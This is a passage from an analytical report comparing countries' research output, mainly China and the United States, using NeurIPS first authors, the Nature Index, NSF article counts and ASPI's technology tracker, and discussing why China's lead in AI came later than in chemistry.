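| France | 3rd | 9th | 96 | 303 | 455 or fewer |

South Korea's NeurIPS authorships grew more than fivefold between 2020 and 2025, while the number of papers the conference accepted nearly tripled. According to the Carnegie Endowment, 77% of the NeurIPS 2025 authors who earned their first degree in South Korea work there, a retention rate second only to that of the United States (89%) and well above Europe's (60%).

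The Carnegie Endowment ranks KAIST, South Korea's leading technical university, third in the world for producing top AI researchers, up twelve places since 2022. Carnegie counts people, so prolific authors matter less than in Paper Copilot's count of authorships, where KAIST is not among the top eight.

South Korea is also third in notable AI models. Stanford HAI lists five South Korean models for 2025, four of them from LG AI Research, and two from all of Europe.

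In the Carnegie ranking, the National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. AI World singles out both, along with KAIST and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which was founded only in 2019. The United Arab Emirates led 28 papers at NeurIPS 2025, as many as India.

The countries that lost share still grew, but more slowly than the conference. British authorships rose by 59% between 2020 and 2025, while the total for the eight leading countries rose by 270%. Sergey Ivanov, a researcher at the advertising company Criteo, found Chinese institutions on 259 accepted papers in 2020 and British ones on 195 (Synced, 2020). By 2025 China had more than nine times as many first authors as Britain.

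*ML Publication Trends* (Lodha, 2025) compares the 20 institutions with the most authorships at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR from 2010 to 2015 with the top 20 from 2019 to 2023. The earlier list included Cambridge, University College London, Toronto, the Technion in Israel and Inria in France. None of these five was on the later list, where Oxford, ETH Zurich and Mila in Montreal were the only institutions outside the United States and China. Oxford and ETH Zurich had also dropped out of the Carnegie ranking by 2025.

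Britain's position depends heavily on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Lodha told the language model that sorted the affiliations to rename DeepMind "Google", and gave Google's country as the United States. As a result, many British authorships were probably counted as American. This would also inflate Oxford's share of the British total, which Lodha puts at over 27%, the highest for any leading institution in the five largest countries.

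Europe's share of ICLR 2026 was below 10% in Lopushanskyy's analysis, according to the South China Morning Post. AI World put it at about 13% of the affiliations on posters and 15% on talks. The difference is probably due to the top-50 cut-off in Lopushanskyy's chart.

AI World is more optimistic, writing that Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Japan are rapidly narrowing the gap. The NeurIPS figures fit this claim for South Korea and Singapore. Canada has lost ground since 2019, Australia was tenth in both 2016 and 2025, and Japan fell from ninth to joint eleventh.

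Emigration does not seem to explain much of the decline. In Stanford HAI's mobility data, which exclude China, Britain had the second-largest net gain of AI researchers in 2025, after the United States. Canada had a net loss of 7.1. If that figure is a monthly average, Canada lost about 85 people a year, or 0.3% of its 31,450 AI researchers.

### India

India had slightly more AI papers than the United States in Stanford HAI's index for 2024, but it had 28 first authors at NeurIPS 2025, compared with 1,810 for the United States.

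Part of the reason is that the index does not weight papers by venue. Another part is that only 18.5% of India's AI authors and inventors have a doctorate, compared with 42% in the United States, and doctoral students and their supervisors write a large share of the papers at selective conferences.

Many Indian researchers also work abroad, so counts by affiliation credit them to other countries. India had the largest net outflow in Stanford HAI's data for 2025, at 16.9. If that figure is monthly, it amounts to about 200 people a year, a small number compared with the 50,460 in the country, though a disproportionate number of the best may be leaving. The Carnegie Endowment found that India's share of top researchers fell by two percentage points between 2022 and 2025, and that the share of Indian researchers working in the United States also fell. No Indian institution made Carnegie's ranking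 in either year.

### Counting per inhabitant

Small, rich countries rank highest per capita. The first column of numbers is from Stanford HAI, except for South Korea and India, where it is the total divided by population. The second column is The Economist's first-author counts divided by population.

| Country | AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, 2025 | NeurIPS 2025 first authors per million people |
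|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 110.5 | 14 |
| Singapore | 109.5 | 26 |
| Sweden | 80.6 | 2.2 |
| Canada | 76.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 64.8 | 5.3 |
| Germany | 58.1 | 2.5 |
| Israel | 52.0 | 7.6 |
| Britain | 49.6 | 3.3 |
| France | 27.5 | 1.5 |
| South Korea | about 12 | 4.7 |
| India | about 3 | 0.02 |
| China | not covered | 1.5 |

Switzerland and Singapore lead on both measures, but the order below them differs greatly. Sweden is third on the first measure but well behind the United States on the second. South Korea's rate is less than a fifth of the American rate on the first measure and nearly equal to it on the second, which suggests that Zeki, Stanford HAI's data supplier, misses many Korean researchers.

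France has the same number of NeurIPS first authors per head as China. According to The Economist, Digital Science found that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, but fewer per head than the West.

The number of AI researchers per inhabitant is a reasonable guide to how well a country educates and attracts them, but a poor guide to what the country can do with them, because training a leading model takes a large team and a lot of money regardless of population. Switzerland has about 10,000 AI authors and inventors, fewer than a twentieth of the American total.

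Very small countries can also rank high per capita by chance. Luxembourg led three papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 4.4 per million people, which puts it ahead of Canada and Britain. One fewer paper would put it behind both.

Singapore is a single city, and cities with good universities have far more researchers per head than the countries around them, so it might be fairer to compare it with Boston or Beijing. Singapore and Switzerland also recruit heavily from abroad, so their per-capita rates partly reflect education in other countries.

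### Africa and Latin America

Sub-Saharan Africa had 0.83% of the AI papers in Stanford HAI's index for 2024, and Latin America and the Caribbean had 1.21%. Leaving out papers of unknown region raises these shares to 1.3% and 1.9%.

They are smaller still at NeurIPS. In 2025 Kenya and South Africa led one paper each, and Brazil, Chile and Colombia led three each. Together they led 11 of the 5,763 papers, or 0.2%, though their two regions have almost a quarter of the world's people. Nigeria, Mexico and Argentina do not appear on The Economist's list. Stanford HAI counts 11,100 AI authors and inventors in Brazil and 9,980 in Switzerland, but Switzerland led 129 papers to Brazil's three.

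Even research on AI bias is concentrated in a few countries. In the literature that *Whose fairness?* covers, only 11 countries had first authors on ten or more papers.

*Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) sorts conference papers by the World Bank's income groups, using fractional counting by institution. When The Economist's first-author data is sorted by the income groups as of 2025, low-income countries have no papers and lower-middle-income countries have 38, including 28 from India. Upper-middle-income countries account for 38% of the papers, but 99% of those are from China.

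Getting to conferences is one barrier. Canada refused visas to many African researchers who were due to attend NeurIPS in Montreal in 2018 and in Vancouver in 2019. Flights, a hotel and registration can cost more than a doctoral student in a poor country earns in several months. A refused visa usually leaves the paper in the proceedings, but it reduces authorship over time, because people who never attend have fewer chances to meet the co-authors and supervisors who would help them write the next paper.

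Organisers have responded by moving conferences or splitting them. ICLR met in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2023. NeurIPS had a second site in Mexico City in 2025, where NeurIPS (2025) lists an event run by LatinX in AI, a group for Latin American researchers. The 2026 conference opens on 6 December in Sydney, with further sites in Atlanta and Paris. Of its 102 workshops, 48 are in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. NeurIPS (2026) says the main aim of its registration system is fair access for participants worldwide. Researchers who can't get an American visa can try Sydney or Paris, but none of the three sites is in Africa, Latin America or mainland Asia.

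A conference's location affects who takes part. For example, the Association for Computational Linguistics' Asian membership jumped temporarily around its Beijing meeting. The effect of location on who writes papers is much less clear. Mexico had no first authors at NeurIPS 2025, but this is not evidence about the Mexico City site's effect, because authors had submitted their papers months before the meeting.

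Computing power remains a barrier even with a new venue. Lodha, a student in India, needed one Nvidia A100 chip just to sort the affiliations for *ML Publication Trends*, and got it through cloud credits that an Indian company had given to the Indian Institute of Technology in Gandhinagar. The median NLP paper in Chen and colleagues' study had the equivalent of four A100s in 2025. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Researchers elsewhere can rent computers in them, but at prices set for richer customers.

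The Deep Learning Indaba, an annual meeting first held in Johannesburg in 2017, aims to build research capacity within Africa. African students and researchers attend courses and present their work there. In 2025, institutions in sub-Saharan Africa led two papers at NeurIPS. That count is weak evidence against the Indaba, because counts by affiliation leave out Africans who go on to study or work abroad. A fair test would follow African graduates wherever they now work, as the talent trackers do for Chinese graduates, but nobody seems to have published one.

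## Chemistry and other sciences in which China leads

China's lead over the United States is much larger in chemistry than in AI. In 2025 Chinese institutions had 53% of the credit for chemistry papers in the Nature Index, a count of articles in selective journals, and American institutions had 15%. At NeurIPS that year, China had 37% of the first authors and the United States 31%. China also ranks first in the index in the physical, biological, applied, and earth and environmental sciences, while the United States leads in the health and social sciences.

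### The Nature Index

Springer Nature, which publishes the journal *Nature*, launched the Nature Index in 2014. It covers a fixed list of journals chosen for their reputation. According to the index's *Frequently asked questions*, panels of working scientists named the journals they would most like to publish in, without considering citation rates, and a wider survey then checked their choices. The index used the resulting list of 145 natural-science and health-science journals until this year.

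The 2026 edition of the Nature Index, which covers articles from 2025, added 17 journals in the applied sciences, 15 in the social sciences and one conference. Nature Asia's *Nature Index expands to applied and social sciences* (2026) gives the new total as 178 publications and about 125,000 articles.

The index's main measure, Share, uses fractional counting by author, and a second, Count, uses full counting. The list of countries and territories includes Taiwan but not Hong Kong or Macau, so the index presumably counts those two under China.

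| Field | Leader in 2025 | When China took the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | China | 2018 or 2021 |
| Physical sciences | China | 2021 |
| Earth and environmental sciences | China | 2023 or earlier |
| Biological sciences | China | 2025 |
| Applied sciences | China | 2025 or earlier |
| Health sciences | United States | |
| Social sciences | United States | |

This section takes the leading countries from Xinhua's *China remains world's top contributor to high-quality research* (2026) and the dates from several reports, which conflict on chemistry. Chemistry World, the magazine of Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry, reported that China became the top country in chemistry and the physical sciences in 2021. An earlier article in the magazine had already reported a Chinese lead in chemistry, with growth of almost 18% since 2017, which suggests it used 2018 data. The index covered only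 82 journals then, so the change in the journal list may explain the conflicting dates. For earth and environmental sciences, *China’s growing share in research rankings* (2025) confirms a Chinese lead in the 2024 edition, which covers 2023.

China passed the United States in the natural sciences as a whole in 2022, with a Share of about 19,300 to 17,600. By 2024 China led by 32,122 to 22,083 in the natural and health sciences combined, according to UkrINTEI, a Ukrainian institute that reposted *Nature*'s analysis.

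The date when China took the lead in biology is the least certain. The United States still led in 2024, although its Share, adjusted for the number of articles in the index, had fallen by 5.4% in a year while China's had risen by 20.4%. China came first in the next edition, but that edition also changed how articles are assigned to fields. Articles had usually taken the field of their journal, but each is now classified individually. A protein study in *Angewandte Chemie*, a chemistry journal, used to count as chemistry and may now count as biology. Chinese authors write a large share of the articles in chemistry journals, so the change could have raised China's share of biology without any new research. Springer Nature applied the new classification to earlier years too, and on the revised figures China may have been ahead before 2025.

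The growth rates in the new edition also need care, because they probably still include some of the growth in the journals themselves. Adjusted Share rose by 22.4% in China, 9.0% in Japan, 4.2% in the United States, 2.7% in Germany and 2.6% in Britain. The adjustment is supposed to cancel out changes in the total number of articles, so gains in some countries should mean losses in others. With the five largest contributors all gaining, the rest of the world should have lost heavily, yet South Korea's output also grew by almost 10%. The American increase is therefore weak evidence of a recovery from the year before, when its adjusted Share fell by 10.1%.

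eHangzhou's *China leads latest Nature Index rankings, highlighting growing scientific strength* (2026) reports that Chinese institutions took the first 14 places in chemistry, nine of the first ten in earth and environmental sciences, and 51 of the top 100 overall. In *Nature* itself, researchers in China were corresponding authors on more than 200 papers in 2025, roughly one in six of the about 1,200 research articles the journal publishes each year. That is far below China's 53% share of chemistry.

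### What the list of journals includes

Every article in the index has the same weight, whether it appeared in *Nature* or in *Inorganic Chemistry*. A field's influence on the overall ranking therefore depends on how many articles its journals publish.

In a twelve-month period under the old list, the 15 specialist journals that the index classes as chemistry published about 27,000 articles, or 30% of the total. The 65 specialist health journals published fewer than 10,000, because leading medical journals are very selective. For some large physics journals, the index counts only the articles that their editors have marked as important, but it has no such rule for chemistry.

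The way fields are weighted can have a large effect on national totals. China has 53% of chemistry and the United States 15%. If China had 20% of health and the United States 40%, combining the two fields by number of articles would put China ahead by two to one, but giving each field equal weight would reduce that to about 1.3 to one. China's lead in the overall total is partly a result of its strength in fields whose journals publish many articles, but its lead within chemistry does not depend on this weighting.

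For AI, the larger problem is that the index covered no conferences until 2026, so it missed nearly all the papers that AI researchers consider their most important work. Until then, an AI paper counted only if it appeared in a listed journal, such as *Nature* or *Science*.

The new conference does little to change this. *Nature Index looks to expand into applied sciences* (Nature Research Intelligence, December 2025) listed 25 proposed applied-science titles. The only conference among them was IROS, a large robotics meeting, so NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and ACL were left out. Seven of the journals were already in the index, which leaves 17 new journals and IROS, the same numbers as in the final announcement.

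Ten of the 18 new titles concern energy, the environment or cities, including *Applied Energy* and *Environmental Pollution*. Chinese institutions hold the top 31 places in the applied sciences ranking, but it includes almost no mainstream AI research, so it is not evidence about AI.

### All papers

The US National Science Board publishes a very different count in its *Science and Engineering Indicators*. It draws on journals and conference proceedings of all levels in Scopus and uses fractional counting by author. NCSES, the statistical agency within the National Science Foundation, prepared *Discovery* (2026), the part of the 2026 edition on research.

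| Year | China | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 378,661 | 428,049 | 2,193,498 |
| 2016 | 429,614 | 431,848 | 2,335,510 |
| 2017 | 463,411 | 435,539 | 2,425,123 |
| 2022 | 891,697 | 448,935 | 3,238,106 |
| 2024 | 1,078,580 | 439,892 | 3,525,866 |

China overtook the United States in article output in 2017, five years before it did so in the Nature Index for the natural sciences. By 2024 China had 31% of the world's articles and the United States had 12%. American output has hardly changed since 2014, and China accounts for slightly more than half of the growth in the world total.

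China and the United States specialise in different fields. Engineering makes up 27% of Chinese articles and 18% of articles worldwide, so China produces about 291,000 of the world's 635,000 engineering articles, or 46%. Health sciences make up 36% of American articles, so the United States produces about 158,000 health articles, or 20% of the world's total, compared with 12% of articles in all fields.

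This is consistent with the Nature Index, in which American science is strongest in health, but it does not show that the United States leads in the number of health articles. China would match the American total if only 15% of its output were in health, compared with 22% of output worldwide. Which country leads in health could therefore depend on whether one counts all articles or only those in selective journals.

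India's largest field is computer and information sciences, with about 78,000 articles. These make up 30% of India's articles and 16% of the world's total in the field, which helps explain why India ranks high in broad counts of AI papers but low at NeurIPS.

NCSES's *Technical Appendix* (2026) describes Scopus as containing literature with English titles and abstracts, so the count also leaves out Chinese articles that have neither.

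### Highly cited papers

The *Indicators* also measure the share of each country's articles that are among the most cited 1% in their field and year. If every country's work were cited equally, each would have 1% of its articles in this group. In 2022 the United States had 1.7% and China 1.3%, according to the Association of American Universities.

An American article is therefore more likely than a Chinese one to be among the most cited, but China publishes so many more articles that it has more of the most cited ones. Applying the two rates to the 2022 totals gives about 11,600 such articles for China and 7,600 for the United States. Either country's research can be called more influential, depending on whether the comparison uses the rate or the total.

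According to Chemistry World, an analysis of the Web of Science found that China passed the European Union in participation in top research in 2015 and the United States in 2019. China took the lead in total articles in 2017, in highly cited articles in 2019 and in the Nature Index's natural sciences in 2022. These three counts differ in their databases, rules and selectivity, though one might expect a country to move from quantity to influence in this order.

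ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, reports a comparison based on journals instead of individual papers. China had over 35% of the publications in the top 5% of journals in 2022, while the United States and the European Union had about 25% each. China led in engineering, the physical sciences and materials engineering, but not in biomedical and health research. The Nature Index, which covers far fewer journals, shows the same pattern by field for that period.

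The size of China's lead is less certain. A chart in *China's Rise in Global Research*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American economics organisation, shows nearly the same shares for the United States (24%) and the European Union (25%) in the early 2020s, but only about 28% for China. China is first on either figure, but at 28% its share would be about the same as its share of all articles in 2022, while the American share would be almost twice its 14% of all articles.

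### The Critical Technology Tracker

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence think tank in Canberra, ranks countries by their research in technologies it considers strategically important. China leads in 69 of the 74 technologies in the latest ranking, which covers papers from 2021 to 2025 and was described in The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* in March 2026.

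ASPI (2024) uses search terms to find papers on each technology in the Web of Science, including conference papers, and keeps the 10% most cited from each year. It divides the credit for each paper among its authors, and splits an author's share equally if the author lists more than one institution. As a check, it also compares countries by the H-index, the largest number h for which a country has h papers with at least h citations each. When different countries come first on the two measures, ASPI considers the lead too close to call.

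China led in three of 64 technologies in 2003–07 and 57 of 64 in the 2024 edition, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. It led in 66 of 74 in the December 2025 edition and gained three more in March 2026: natural language processing, genetic engineering, and nuclear medicine and radiotherapy. The United States had previously led in those three by a narrow margin. These totals count every lead equally, whether narrow or overwhelming.

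China took the lead in authorships at ACL in 2021 or earlier, years before the tracker showed the change in natural language processing. One reason for the delay is that the tracker counts highly cited papers over a five-year window. If the United States publishes 100 such papers on a technology every year while China publishes 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, China draws level in the third year, but its five-year total does not match the American one until the end of the fifth. The time that papers need to collect citations adds to the delay.

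ASPI also rates the risk that one country will monopolise a technology. A "high" rating requires the leading country to have at least three times as much highly cited research as the next country and at least eight of the top ten institutions. If it has 3.5 times as much research but only four of the top ten institutions, the rating is "low". The 2026 edition rates 41 technologies high, up from 33. They include machine learning and advanced data analytics, which joined the list in March. The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) had already rated computer vision and generative AI high.

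ASPI's high rating for machine learning means that China has at least three times as many points as any other country, but at NeurIPS 2025 it had only about 1.2 times as many first authors as the United States. The United States was slightly ahead among the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024. ASPI's top 10% includes far more papers than NeurIPS or the top 100, among them applied work in engineering journals, where China is strongest. The tracker's machine-learning category therefore covers many papers that apply established methods to practical problems, as well as papers that introduce new methods.

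The choice of technologies may also favour China. Wang Yanbo, who studies science policy at the University of Hong Kong, points out in *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, a *Nature* news story reposted by e-mc2.gr, that China is more likely to lead in new technologies, where it has concentrated its efforts, than in established ones such as semiconductor chips. If the list included more of the established technologies, China might lead in fewer.

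ASPI's ranking of countries by researchers differs from its ranking by papers. The United States employs more authors of the most cited 1% and 10% of papers from 2020 to 2024 than any other country. These data come from profiles on ORCID, a register of researchers' identities and careers, and many researchers have no profile or an incomplete one. If researchers in China fill in their profiles less often than those in America, the data will undercount top authors in China. Differences in the number of authors per paper could also contribute to the gap between the rankings, because ASPI divides a paper's credit among its authors but counts each person once in its data on talent.

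The tracker measures published research, which ASPI treats as a sign of future capability. A Chinese lead in it does not prove that Chinese companies make the best products. Like the conference counts, the tracker omits research that American AI companies do not publish.

### Paper mills and inflated citations

Paper mills are businesses that produce fraudulent articles and sell authorship of them. NCSES cites research that found their output doubling every 1.5 years as one reason not to rely on article counts alone. Countries whose universities reward the number of publications are more exposed to the problem, and the effect is probably largest in counts, such as those in the *Indicators*, that include minor journals.

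Counting only highly cited papers excludes most of these articles, but researchers who cite one another heavily can push their own papers into the top 1%. Because that group is a fixed proportion of all papers, this displaces other people's work. Home bias can have a similar effect without fraud, because researchers in a country with many scientists can cite their compatriots' papers often enough to lift them above the threshold.

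Lists of individual researchers are even easier to distort. Clarivate, which owns the Web of Science, publishes an annual list of highly cited researchers, which universities use in their publicity and some rankings use in their scores. Clarivate removes candidates whose records suggest manipulation, for example by citing themselves or a small circle of colleagues unusually often. In 2023 it left out mathematics altogether, because mathematicians cite relatively few papers and a small group of cooperating authors can therefore put an obscure article among the most cited in the field.

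The Nature Index does not use citations, so citation rings cannot raise a country's Share. Editors and reviewers have biases, but these are unlikely to favour Chinese chemists by enough to produce a lead of 53% to 15%.

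## Why the United States led in AI while China led elsewhere

In 2025, China led NeurIPS in first authors for the first time, four to seven years after it took the lead in chemistry's selective journals. Analysts usually attribute the longer American lead in AI to immigration, company laboratories, the habits of Chinese universities or the size of China's scientific workforce. To explain the contrast, a cause must have worked differently in AI than in chemistry. The quality of American universities, for example, can't explain why the United States stayed ahead longer in AI, because they are excellent in chemistry too.

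### Researchers from abroad

When a Chinese graduate takes a job in an American laboratory, the United States gains a researcher and China loses one, so the difference between their totals shifts by two.

CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, identified leading AI researchers at US institutions between 2010 and 2021 by combining lists of the 100 with the most AI papers, the 100 with the most citations and the 100 with the highest h-index. Removing duplicates left 217 people, whose careers CSET staff researched by hand. Seventy percent had come from abroad or studied there, including 50 from China, 14 from India and 10 from Britain. In September 2022, 87% of the 217 still had an American affiliation.

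The 70% would include an American with an Oxford doctorate, which raises the figure, but CSET's staff left out anyone whose background was unclear, which lowers it. The 87% is probably too high as a general estimate of how many stay. CSET ranked people only by the work they did at American institutions, so someone who left after two years had little chance of making the list.

American chemistry also depends on immigrants, but less than computer science does. Students on temporary visas earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science and roughly two-fifths of those in the physical sciences, according to the National Science Foundation's surveys of new doctorates. That difference could explain part of the contrast between the two fields, but probably not a contrast lasting several years.

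The United States also lost its lead even though its reliance on immigrants had not fallen much. Immigration kept the American total high, but China trained and employed many more researchers at home.

### Visas and jobs since 2020

The US government began to restrict part of this immigration in 2020. A presidential proclamation that took effect on 1 June barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they had ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces. In 2021 CSET estimated that the order could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start graduate degrees in science and engineering in the United States each year.

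The Trump administration went further in 2025 by tightening the rules for international students and starting to revoke the visas of Chinese students with ties to their government, KrASIA reported. That September it introduced a $100,000 charge for bringing a worker into the country on a new H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled employees.

China, by contrast, opened a new visa for young scientists and engineers in October 2025 and offers foreigners generous research grants. Few have come, judging by the headline of a 2026 Straits Times article, *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers*. The NeurIPS 2025 data are too early to show the visa's effect, because researchers submitted those papers in May 2025.

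The Carnegie Endowment suggests two reasons why more Chinese researchers now stay in China: AI jobs there are easier to find, and American visas are harder to get. The jobs probably matter more. The share of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree who worked in the United States fell from 56% in 2019 to about 25% in 2025. If the 2020 visa order had kept out 5,000 of every 19,000 students, the top of CSET's range, and nothing else had changed, the share would have fallen only to about 41%, even if everyone in the 2025 sample had applied after the order. Some students may also not apply because they expect a refusal, but there would have to be a very large number of them to explain the rest of the fall.

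Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in a Nikkei article republished by KrASIA that five or ten years earlier, a researcher who wanted to do the best AI work had to move to the United States. In the same article, a Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance said that frontier work was now available in China too. ByteDance, Ant Group and the video company Kuaishou had stands at NeurIPS 2025, where they hoped to recruit Chinese graduates of American universities.

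*The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reports that a growing number of AI researchers are going back to China. One is Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent. Such cases attract attention, but most of the change comes from people who never left China.

In *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, Hsiao (2026) describes the Hoover Institution's argument, based on its study of DeepSeek's staff, that visa curbs and export controls alone can no longer close the gap because China now produces leading researchers who never studied or worked abroad. This makes immigration policy a less effective way to restore the American lead.

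### Company laboratories and computing power

In the 2010s several American companies ran large AI laboratories and let their staff publish. Letting them publish helped the companies recruit, because a new PhD who kept writing papers could still return to a university later. According to Caixin's timeline of NeurIPS, Google's researchers presented the transformer at the conference in 2017, and competitors everywhere were free to use it.

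Of the 100 most-cited researchers on CSET's list, 61 worked in industry, more than in the most-published and highest-h-index groups combined. Google and Microsoft employed about a quarter of all the researchers on the list. But about 74% of them worked mainly at universities while they were publishing, so company laboratories explain the American lead in citations better than the lead in number of papers.

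The role of companies also distinguishes AI from chemistry more clearly than immigration does. Chemical companies do a lot of research, but they protect most of it with patents or secrecy, and none has been as prominent in chemistry's leading journals as Google was at NeurIPS in the 2010s.

Stanford HAI's figures on notable AI models also suggest that the US lead came from companies. Since 2014, Google has produced 191 of these models, Meta 86 and OpenAI 59, while Alibaba, the most prolific Chinese company, has produced 25. The leading American and Chinese universities, Stanford and Tsinghua, have produced 26 each.

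Some analysts also argue that the companies led because they had the most computing power. Large experiments need thousands of chips, which few universities can afford. The evidence that this applies to papers is weak. Chen and colleagues found that, in the NLP literature, ten times as much hardware was associated with only a slightly higher citation rank. The United States has also restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet the number of NeurIPS authors working in China more than tripled between the 2022 and 2025 conferences.

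Computing power probably matters more for building the largest models. Stanford HAI finds that American models use the most computation in training, but it cannot fully confirm this for recent years because American developers have stopped reporting the figures.

Companies now account for a moderately larger share of AI papers in the United States than in China, at about a quarter compared with 18% in the 2024 index. These shares are hard to reconcile with the index's worldwide figure of 11.5%, because Europe's share is not tiny either. Stanford HAI may have counted papers from more than one kind of institution differently in the two charts.

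### What Chinese universities rewarded

From the 1990s, many Chinese universities tied promotions, grants and bonuses to articles in journals covered by the Science Citation Index (SCI). Quan, Chen and Shu's *Publish or impoverish* (2017) is based on 168 documents about cash rewards at 100 universities. The rewards ranged from $30 to $165,000 per paper.

This system suited chemists and materials scientists, who publish their best work in indexed journals anyway, but not machine-learning researchers. The SCI does not cover conference proceedings, so a paper at NeurIPS could earn its author less than an article in a minor engineering journal.

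In 2016 China published almost exactly as many articles as the United States across all the sciences, but only 54% as many papers at 521 computer science conferences (8,573 to 15,772). These figures come from *The impact of conference ranking systems in computer science* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2018), which covered only conferences on at least one of two national ranking lists and so left out many small meetings in China.

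One of the two lists was the China Computer Federation's, which was China's answer to the problem of conference papers. It grades both conferences and journals in ten fields, from A for the best venues to C, and the Federation revises it every few years. According to the *CCF Recommended List of International Conferences and Periodicals* (2019), 30 of the Federation's technical committees submitted 233 proposals for the fifth edition, 150 of them about conferences.

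Some universities write their own conference rankings. Tsinghua University's *TH CPL*, for example, puts the computer-networking conference INFOCOM in class A and another, Globecom, in class B. Tsinghua wrote the list for its degree requirements, so its doctoral students know in advance which conferences will help them graduate.

Li and colleagues tested whether the Federation's list changed where Chinese researchers published. They collected 728,425 papers from 2005 to 2016 and compared conferences of each class with unlisted ones, first for 2010–2012 and then for 2014–2016. They controlled for conference size, citations, location, subfield and author reputation.

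| Class on the Federation's list | Extra Chinese papers compared with an unlisted conference, 2010–2012 | The same, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 155% | 341% |
| B | 161% | 241% |
| C | 168% | 185% |

In the early period, Chinese authors favoured listed conferences but did not distinguish between the classes. Later, a class A conference attracted about 4.4 times as many Chinese papers as a similar unlisted one, and a class C conference fewer than three times as many. Authors in the United States, Germany, India and Australia showed no such shift, so a worldwide trend can't explain it.

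If Chinese research was improving quickly, more of it would have reached the best conferences even without the Federation's list. Li and colleagues' other results give this some support. They indexed China's share of papers at the listed conferences each year, setting its average share for the whole period to 100. The index rose from 44 in 2005 to 91 in 2009 and 137 in 2015. About half of the increase therefore came before the Federation published its list, which they date to 2010 in some places and 2012 in others.

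They also found that the Australian CORE ranking seemed to influence Chinese authors only in the early period, and concluded that the Federation's list had replaced it. The effects of the two lists are hard to separate for top conferences, though, because 30 of the Federation's 32 class A conferences are also in CORE's highest class.

The China Computer Federation left ICLR out of the 2022 edition of its list of recommended conferences. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)* now includes it among the Federation's class A conferences for 2026. The seventh edition of the list came out in March 2026, according to NeverGpDzy's *CCF Recommended International Academic Conferences and Journals, 7th Edition (Updated March 2026)* (2026), a personal website. Authors had submitted their papers for ICLR 2026 the previous September, and Chinese institutions already had the largest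 share of affiliations among the accepted ones. The Federation's approval was therefore not necessary for that lead, although universities with their own lists could have rewarded ICLR papers earlier.

The reverse case, a demotion, is less informative than it looks. The Federation downgraded IJCAI, one of the oldest AI conferences. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, reports that Chinese researchers did not submit less to the 2026 meeting, though visa problems kept many of them from attending. But IJCAI usually closes submissions in January, so if the downgrade came with the March edition, most authors had submitted before they knew about it.

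### The 2020 evaluation reforms

In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities to stop using SCI counts as a direct measure of quality and banned cash rewards for papers. Evaluators were to read a few "representative works" from each candidate, and in basic research about a third of these were normally to come from Chinese journals.

The science ministry also defined three kinds of high-quality paper: articles in Chinese journals with international influence, articles in leading international journals, and papers presented at top conferences. The third category benefited AI researchers by giving official standing to the venues they cared about most. Chemists lost their bonuses without a comparable benefit.

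China's share of chemistry papers in the selective journals of the Nature Index kept rising after 2020. If the old rewards had been the main reason for its strength in the field, that growth should have slowed. Chinese authors were already submitting as many papers to ACL as Americans in 2019, so the reforms did not start China's rise at AI conferences. Universities may have applied the new rules loosely, and habits built up over two decades would take time to change in any case.

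Incentives probably do more to explain where Chinese computer scientists sent their papers than how much research they did. Official recognition is still a strong means of influence, as the sanctions dispute of March 2026 showed. The China Association for Science and Technology's *Statement* (2026) withdrew recognition from NeurIPS papers and redirected travel money to other meetings, many of them in China.

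### Graduates, money and factories

China trains more scientists than any other country. CSET projected in 2021 that Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 doctorates a year in science, engineering and mathematics by 2025, compared with about 40,000 at American ones. China's research spending, adjusted for prices, had almost reached the American level by 2023, according to the OECD.

Having many researchers is a particular advantage in laboratory sciences. A chemistry group with twice as many students can make and test roughly twice as many compounds. China's factories also create demand for the results. China accounts for more than 40% of the world's chemical sales and nearly 30% of its manufacturing, so a Chinese specialist in catalysts or battery materials has many potential partners and employers nearby. The large share of engineering in China's publications fits this explanation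 well.

Funding also helps explain American strengths. The US National Institutes of Health spent about $47 billion in 2024, and health is the main scientific field in which the United States still leads the Nature Index.

Scale doesn't easily explain the contrast, because AI should benefit from it too. Students can run experiments on computers as well as in a laboratory, and Chinese companies have plenty of uses for AI. Scale could still explain the delay if China expanded its training in AI later than in chemistry, and there are signs that it did. The Ministry of Education approved the first undergraduate degrees in AI, at 35 universities, in 2019. The first class graduated in 2023, and those who went straight on to a doctorate were finishing their second year when NeurIPS 2025 took submissions. They can't have been most of China's authors that year, but later classes are much larger.

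### Late rather than exceptional

AI may be a late part of China's scientific rise rather than the exception implied by the explanations so far. In selective journals, China took the lead in chemistry several years before biology, and it is still behind in health. AI, where China took the lead at NeurIPS in 2025, falls in the middle of this sequence.

China also seems to have caught up in AI in much the same order as in science generally.

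| Measure | AI | All or most sciences |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | China ahead in journals from 2017 and at conferences from 2019 | China ahead from 2017 |
| Highly cited papers | Level in 2019 (most-cited 5%) | China ahead from 2019 (most-cited 1%) |
| Selective venues | China ahead at ACL by 2021 and at NeurIPS in 2025 | China ahead from 2022 (Nature Index, natural sciences) |
| The 100 most-cited papers of a year | United States ahead in 2024, by 46 to 41 | No equivalent |
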